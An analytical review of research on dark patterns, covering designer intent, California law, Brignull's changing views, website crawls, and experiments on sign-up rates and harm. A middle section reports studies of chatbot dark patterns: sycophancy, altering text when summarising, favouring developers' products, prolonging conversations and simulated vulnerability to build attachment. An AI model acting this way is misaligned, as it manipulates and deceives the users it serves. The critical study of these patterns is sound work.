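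Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää presented *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns* in November 2025 and published it in April 2026. The review examines how researchers deal with the problem of designer intent, concentrating on four of the most cited papers that classify dark patterns: Bösch and colleagues (2016) on privacy, Gray and colleagues (2018) on design practice, Mathur and colleagues (2019) on shopping sites, and Luguri and Strahilevitz.

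All four describe designers as acting with malicious intent, but three of them also allow for other explanations. Luguri and Strahilevitz use the word "knowingly" but accept that dark patterns can arise by accident. Havinen and colleagues add findings from other studies and sort the causes into two groups.

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Malice | Lack of technical or design skill |
| Deciding that a doubtful design is acceptable, for example to meet a business goal or follow a trend | Lack of awareness of user psychology |
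| Pressure from others, such as clients or managers | Lack of understanding of the ethical consequences |
| | A wish to help users |
| | Accident |
| | Users interpreting the design in a way the designer did not expect |

"A wish to help users" is an odd entry in the second column, since a designer with that wish may have chosen every detail on purpose without intending the harm. Much of the dispute comes from treating whether the designer intended the design and whether they intended the harm as one question. A manager who pre-selects travel insurance, for example, certainly means to sell more of it, but may sincerely believe that travellers ought to have it.

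The review mainly criticizes researchers for making claims about designers' intent without evidence. One workshop proposal stated that dark patterns are "generally defined" as intentional and cited three papers, none of which had studied designers' intentions. On the other side, Gray and colleagues also cited no evidence when they later wrote that dark patterns have unwanted consequences "regardless of designer's intent".

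Havinen and colleagues also criticise Brignull's early statement that dark patterns "are not mistakes", because it implies malice without identifying whose. They add that his later definition, about tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to, does not name a responsible party either. Both criticisms are fair, but the review doesn't mention that people can apply the later definition by studying users, without having to guess what the designers intended. Brignull has not responded to the review, which is a small study and openly selective in its choice of papers.

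California largely judges dark patterns by their effects. Its privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) states, "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." If a company uses a dark pattern to get people to agree to the use of their data, their agreement does not count as consent.

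Havinen and colleagues quote a version of the Californian wording that applies "regardless of a business's intent". The regulation reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* is less absolute, treating intent as "not determinative" but still "a factor to be considered". A company that did not mean to impair people's choices may still be responsible if it knows about the effect and leaves the design in place. Deliberate ignorance can also count against it.

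*California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, explains how a company may create a dark pattern without meaning to. A new law requires the company to offer a privacy choice, and the company tacks it onto an existing page where users cannot easily find it.

Havinen and colleagues ask what separates a dark pattern from bad design if the definition ignores intent completely. They warn that a definition based only on effects could merge dark patterns with antipatterns, the mistakes that Brignull originally distinguished from dark patterns.

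### How Brignull's view changed

Brignull's 2023 book, Deceptive Patterns, suggests a possible reply. He writes that deceptive patterns are not always the product of careful craftsmanship and that "sometimes they're just profitable accidents". His example is a subscription offer that fails to explain its continuing charges because the writer was careless. Revenue surges, and the business comes to rely on the money, perhaps without understanding where it comes from. In chapter 12 he adds that good intentions "don't absolve you" from the responsibility to prevent harm.

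This is a change from 2010, when he contrasted dark patterns with mistakes, but he has not dropped intent entirely. In the chapter that allows for accidents, he also writes that companies can use the same research methods to help or harm users, and that "it depends on the intent of the business owner". The 2010 wording did not specify whose intent mattered, and he now looks to the business's intent. He also thinks that a product manager, the person in charge of a product or feature, should know why a deceptive pattern exists and how it makes money, and he recommends remembering this when deciding whom to subpoena.

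The word "profitable" could separate dark patterns from bad design, though Brignull doesn't use it for that. A confusing page that earns nothing for anyone would be an ordinary mistake. A checkout page that crashes is bad for both the shopper and the shop, so the shop has good reason to fix it. A vague subscription offer costs the customer money and earns the company money, so it tends to survive. Someone may have written it by accident, but once the company has seen the complaints, keeping it is a decision. California's rule about known effects follows much the same logic, and investigators can realistically find the evidence it requires, such as complaints and test results.

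### Designs that nobody chose

Automated testing makes it even harder to find a person who intended the result. In his chapter on AI, Brignull describes advertising tools from Facebook and Google that show people many versions of an advertisement and automatically keep the one that gets the most clicks. A human supplies the versions and presses "run", but the most misleading version can win without anyone choosing it because it misleads. He expected AI to extend this to whole websites, with software that writes and tests its own pages. Without ethical or legal limits on such a system, he writes in Deceptive Patterns, "deceptive patterns are inevitable", because they are common, easy to build and usually get more clicks than honest designs.

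Brignull predicted problems with tools that generate interfaces from a written request, because they are trained on existing websites, many of which contain deceptive patterns. A junior designer who asks for a cookie notice that "encourages opt-in" might get a deceptive one without asking for it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate the question of intent further because no one writes their individual replies. Brignull notes that a model can give different answers to the same input, so a business will struggle to account for how it treats its users. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) that the usual focus on visible interface tricks misses deception in default settings, automated suggestions and conversation.

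*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure dark patterns in language models, shows how difficult it is to apply the concept to them. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and used three language models to judge the replies. The judging models detected the behaviour in 48 percent of conversations. "Sneaking" (here, changing the sense of a text while rewriting or summarising it) appeared in 79 percent, and sycophancy (dishonesty that reinforces what the user already believes) in 13 percent. The tested models are now long out of date, and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

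Some of the categories also stretch the concept. "Harmful generation", for example, includes advice on committing crimes. A chatbot that gives such advice may be dangerous, but it has not tricked a user who asked for it. The researchers also write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Their test recorded what the models produced but could not establish why, so they are inferring intent from output, a habit that Havinen and colleagues criticise.

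There is better evidence that models from the same company tended to have similar scores. Kran and colleagues think this may reflect the companies' values and policies, as well as shared training data and methods. If so, developers influence how manipulative their chatbots are, even without choosing particular replies.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reach a similar view in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group. The report lists 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, including false assurances of privacy, prolonging conversations that the user wants to end, and simulated vulnerability that encourages emotional attachment. The researchers count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it, but they note that companies can tune models to encourage longer conversations or adopt a friendlier tone, and that differences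 between platforms suggest these choices matter.

The list is drawn from earlier research and the effects discussed are mostly hypothetical, so it does not show how common the patterns are. It also includes "hallucinations", the confident but false statements that chatbots produce. Most of these are errors that do not benefit the company, and calling them dark patterns creates the confusion with bad design that Havinen and colleagues warned about. The term fits much better when flattery keeps people talking to a product they pay for.

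Brignull has said little about chatbots since his book. His site's reading list includes the Center for Democracy & Technology's report with a one-sentence description. In *Beyond Clicks and Tricks*, an online discussion in January 2026 (Brignull, Leiser and Stribley, 2026), Brignull covered the history of deceptive design, and Mark Leiser, the lawyer on his team, covered algorithms and AI. Brignull's remark about profitable accidents still applies to a chatbot whose flattery nobody planned. A developer may be surprised when a test first reveals the flattery, but has less excuse after leaving it in the next version because users stay longer.

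## What studies of websites and users show

Critics also object that claims about dark patterns went beyond the evidence. Brignull's site collected examples that had annoyed its contributors. These examples cannot show how common the designs are, whether they change what people do, or whether they leave anyone worse off. The Travelocity screen, for instance, shows that one travel agent pre-selected insurance in July 2010, but not how many other companies did the same, how many customers paid by mistake, or how many of those customers minded. The Center for Growth and Opportunity told the FTC in 2021 that evidence of widespread harm from designs that escape existing law was "sparse". Researchers have since produced good evidence about how the designs affect behaviour, but their counts of how common the designs are remain open to dispute, and they know least about harm.

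### How common the designs are

The best-known count comes from Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the study whose taxonomy Brignull prefers for his expert-witness work. They wanted to examine more shops than people could visit by hand, so they used software to do the visiting and judged the results themselves:

1. They took a list of 361,102 popular websites, used a classification service to pick out the shops, and kept the 19,455 that were in English.
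2. A crawler, which is a program that browses automatically, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these sites.
3. A second crawler behaved like a customer. It chose a size or colour, added the product to the basket and headed for the checkout, saving text and screenshots on the way.
4. Software removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 1.3 million pieces of text into 10,277 clusters of similar wording.
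5. One researcher narrowed these down to 1,768 clusters of interest. The team then used the screenshots and visits to the sites to decide which ones contained dark patterns.

The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1 percent of the sample. Two of them coded the same 200 clusters, and their agreement scored 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but people who had studied the same examples still disagreed about some cases. Brignull writes on deceptive.design that the team used a machine-learning algorithm "which revealed" the 1,818 instances. This overstates the software's role, since people decided what counted as a dark pattern.

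Mathur and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Their analysis used only text, so it would usually miss a design that relied on colour or size. The crawler covered only product, basket and checkout pages, and in a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from 66.

Most of the 1,818 instances it found were fairly mild. Low-stock messages accounted for 632, countdown timers for 393, and messages about other shoppers' activity for 313. Sneak into basket, one of Brignull's original types, appeared seven times.

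### A recount of the same data

The Center used these results to argue that worrying designs are rare. It kept only the three types it thought best fitted its own definition: sneaking products into baskets (7 sites), hiding costs (5) and making cancellation difficult (31). That left 43 sites, or 0.4 percent. The Center had no new data and did not recheck any websites, so the whole gap between 11.1 and 0.4 percent comes from what each side counted.

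The Center dismissed the three largest types on the assumption that sites were "being truthful about low stocks or visits". A lot depends on this, because a false stock message creates a false impression, which is what the Center's definition requires. Mathur and colleagues had already checked some of the messages, by revisiting the sites every four hours for five days and inspecting the code behind them:

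- 157 timers, on 140 sites, either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. That is 40 percent of all the timers they found.
- 29 activity messages, on 20 sites, were false or misleading. Most of these sites generated them at random.
- 17 low-stock messages, on 17 sites, were false. Sixteen of the sites reduced the number on a fixed schedule, and the other made up a new number each time the page loaded.

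The researchers identified 234 deceptive instances in all, on 183 sites. The Center's comment does not mention them. Its assumption about stocks and visits does not cover timers, the type with the most proven falsehoods, or hidden subscriptions, which look like a single payment or a free trial but then keep charging the customer. The crawl found hidden subscriptions on 13 sites.

| What counts | Sites | Share of 11,286 sites |
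|---|---|---|
| Everything that Mathur and colleagues classed as a dark pattern | 1,254 | 11.1% |
| Designs that they found to be deceptive | 183 | 1.6% |
| The Center's three types | 43 | 0.4% |
| The Center's three types, plus hidden subscriptions and the designs found to be deceptive | 183 to 239 | 1.6% to 2.1% |

The last row applies the Center's idea of a false impression more consistently than the Center did. It is a range because some sites may belong to more than one group. The result is at least four times the Center's figure but still far below 11 percent, so the Center is right that most of the original total consists of messages nobody has shown to be false, which would include the honest bootseller's notice that two pairs are left.

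No one has shown that the remaining messages are true, either. The researchers skipped activity messages that came from a shop's own server, because they could not see how the shop produced them. They also skipped stock figures that stayed the same between visits.

The crawler was also badly suited to finding the types the Center kept. It never bought anything, so it could detect difficult cancellation only where a site described the procedure. Hidden costs often appear after a customer has filled in delivery and payment details. A low count of these designs is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

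The Center added that a shopper's chance of encountering a dark pattern is probably even lower, since a few sites such as Amazon and Walmart account for so much online shopping. This follows only if the biggest sites are less likely than others to have dark patterns, but Mathur and colleagues found that popular sites were more likely to have them. Amazon also later settled the FTC's case over Prime.

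The crawl also produced unusually direct evidence about designers' intent. The researchers identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with activity messages, and two of these openly advertised fake ones. One had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", and the other promised that its plugin would "create fake orders of the selected products".

### Whether the designs change behaviour

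Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in a law journal in 2021, reports two experiments on large samples of Americans. In the first, 1,963 people took an online survey that seemed to be about privacy. Near the end, it offered them a service to protect their data and monitor their credit history, free at first and then for a monthly fee. According to the University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches, participants believed that their own money was at stake. The researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

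Brignull's chapter *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*, on deceptive.design, reproduces some of the screens. The control group saw the offer with two plain choices, "Accept" and "Decline". In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" had to select "I do not want to protect my data or credit history", then pick a reason from a list that included "My credit rating is already bad". The aggressive version added more steps and more pressure, with a timer that stopped people from clicking through quickly.

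In the control group, 11.3 percent signed up, compared with 25.8 percent in the mild condition and 41.9 percent in the aggressive one. The aggressive version multiplied sign-ups by 3.7. Both the law school's article, which gives the increase as "more than four times", and the summary in Brignull's reading list, which says aggressive designs quadrupled sign-ups, exaggerate this slightly. The mild result is arguably more important, because a few extra clicks and some loaded wording led about 14 more people in every hundred to accept a service that few wanted when it was offered plainly.

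People reported more negative feelings after the aggressive version, but not after the mild one. This weakens the prediction in the Center's comment that companies hoping for repeat business would avoid dark patterns because customers would punish them. Customers may well punish companies for the aggressive kind, but a company using the mild version could double its sign-ups without making people noticeably angrier. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones, so it may harm some groups more than others.

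The second experiment, on nearly 4,000 people, tested designs separately to see which worked. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were the most effective. Loaded language and claims that other people had accepted worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now had no detectable effect. In both experiments, the price of the service made no real difference to people who faced dark patterns.

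This ranking makes it hard to combine the experiments with the crawl. Mathur and colleagues found that low-stock messages and timers, which depend on urgency, were the most common types on shopping sites, while they found only nine trick questions and five cases of hidden costs. They linked the urgency messages to people's tendency to overvalue scarce things, but took that link from earlier psychology and did not test it on shoppers. Brignull argues similarly in *From homo economicus to homo manipulable*, moving from known weaknesses in human reasoning to companies that exploit them. The theory may be right, and a deadline on identity protection is a poor test of how people react to the last pair of boots in their size. But the null result is a good reason to test a design before assuming it works.

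The experiments have other limits. People finishing a survey may click more carelessly than people spending money on a shopping site. Participants did not have to enter a card number, and some would presumably have cancelled before the free period ended, so the sign-up rates don't show how much money people would have lost. The first experiment also combined several designs in each version, so it can't show which of them affected sign-ups.

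In two later experiments, reported in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that dark patterns worked on people of all kinds, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. This conflicts with Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding on education. They also found that dark patterns became less effective when people had to enter payment details. The earlier sign-up rates may therefore overstate how many people would sign up at a shop where customers type in their card number, though less so at one that already has it stored.

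Another weakness is that when someone accepts an offer of identity protection, it's hard to know whether they wanted it. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues addressed this in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025) by telling participants to choose the most private settings they could on a video-streaming site. Obstruction, pre-selected options and confusing wording led many of them to give up information even though they understood the task. This is close to Brignull's definition, because people ended up doing something they were trying not to do. However, the researchers set the goal, and people at home may care less about their settings or have more patience with them.

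### Whether the designs do harm

A design can change behaviour without harming anyone, as the British organ-donor page did. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer wanted researchers to state what is wrong with each design, and in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* they also proposed ways to measure the harm.

They illustrate this with a form from the gym chain Virgin Active, where people who wanted no marketing had to untick one box and leave the next one ticked. What a researcher would measure depends on the value at stake:

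| Value | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|
| Individual welfare | Whether people's choices match their preferences less often than on a plainly worded form, or cost them more money |
| Collective welfare | Whether people trust online services less after using the form |
| Compliance with the law | Whether people shown the form can correctly explain what each box does |
| Individual autonomy | Whether people notice that they have a choice at all |

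Most of these tests need something to compare the design with. The three researchers suggest a version without the suspect feature, a competitor's page, or whatever the law or users' reasonable expectations require. Such a comparison lets a researcher say that one design misleads more people than another, though it does not produce a neutral design, which may not exist.

Someone also has to decide how large a difference is too large. Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed treating a design as a dark pattern if it more than doubles the rate at which people accept. They reasoned that more than half of those who accepted would have refused the plain version, so the design probably changed the decision of any given customer who accepted. By their figures, about 56 percent of the people who signed up in the mild condition and 73 percent in the aggressive one would have refused the plain version, assuming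 that the designs put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted.

The rule gives odd results at the extremes. A design that raised acceptance from 1 percent to 3 percent would fail, though it influenced only two people in a hundred, while one that raised it from 50 percent to 90 percent would pass, though it influenced forty. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer accept that any threshold needs a moral justification as well as a number. They also concede that people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure, which is a serious problem for the welfare test in particular.

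The European Commission expects the Digital Fairness Act and related measures to save consumers €13.7 billion a year, or roughly €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the total includes the value of people's lost time as well as their money. Including time is reasonable, since a long cancellation process mainly wastes time, but it makes the total depend heavily on how an hour is valued.

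The figure also covers much more than dark patterns. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal, which extends to influencer marketing, addictive features and personalised pricing. The figure is a forecast of what the whole package would achieve, made by the institution that wants it adopted. It cannot be used to work out how much money people lose to fake timers or hidden subscriptions.

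### How Brignull uses the research

Brignull has not directly answered the charge that his evidence was thin, and has not replied to the Center's recount. He comes closest in *Harms caused by deceptive patterns*, the introduction to a part of his 2023 book. There he calls deceptive patterns "very common" and writes that "the evidence is overwhelming". He cites studies that found them in 99 percent of cookie notices on 300 news and magazine sites, 64 percent of shopping sites in Chile, and 37 percent of 399 online shops checked by European authorities.

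Those percentages differ so much partly because the researchers were looking at different things. One of Brignull's sources, a study by Moser and colleagues, does not belong on the list. They found that 75 percent of the American shopping sites they reviewed had at least sixteen features that encourage impulse buying, but the features they counted include product reviews and discounts, and Mathur and colleagues say that most such features are not dark patterns. Brignull's list supports the claim that objectionable designs are easy to find, at least in cookie notices, but it does not reliably show how common deception is.

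His evidence on harm, in *Harm to individuals*, is more varied and covers both money and feelings. For example, in a survey by the British charity Citizens Advice, people reported losing £50 to £100 a year on unwanted subscriptions. When Simon Shaw showed 2,102 British people hotel-booking pages with pressure-selling messages, 34 percent reacted with a negative emotion such as contempt or disgust. Neither survey proves that a particular design caused a particular loss, but both provide evidence about harm and not just clicks.

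Brignull also suggests that fines and settlements indicate the scale of financial harm, but they are a poor guide because the amounts depend partly on the law, the strength of the evidence and how much the company can pay. His most dramatic number comes from a 2022 study of more than 70,000 users by Chile's consumer agency. Changing whether a site's cookies were on or off by default changed the share of people who allowed them by 94 percentage points.

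This is evidence of how people behaved, though he presents it as evidence of "substantial privacy loss". Nearly everyone kept whatever setting they were given, as employees do with a pension default, so their inaction is weak evidence of which setting they preferred. To show harm, the agency would also have had to find out how many of them objected to the cookies.

Brignull offers a partial excuse for the early reliance on examples. He writes in *Diving into the world of deception* that in 2010 he was "probably the only researcher looking closely" at the subject, and that many academics have joined him since. A site full of screenshots was a reasonable way to start, and it gave later researchers designs to count and test.
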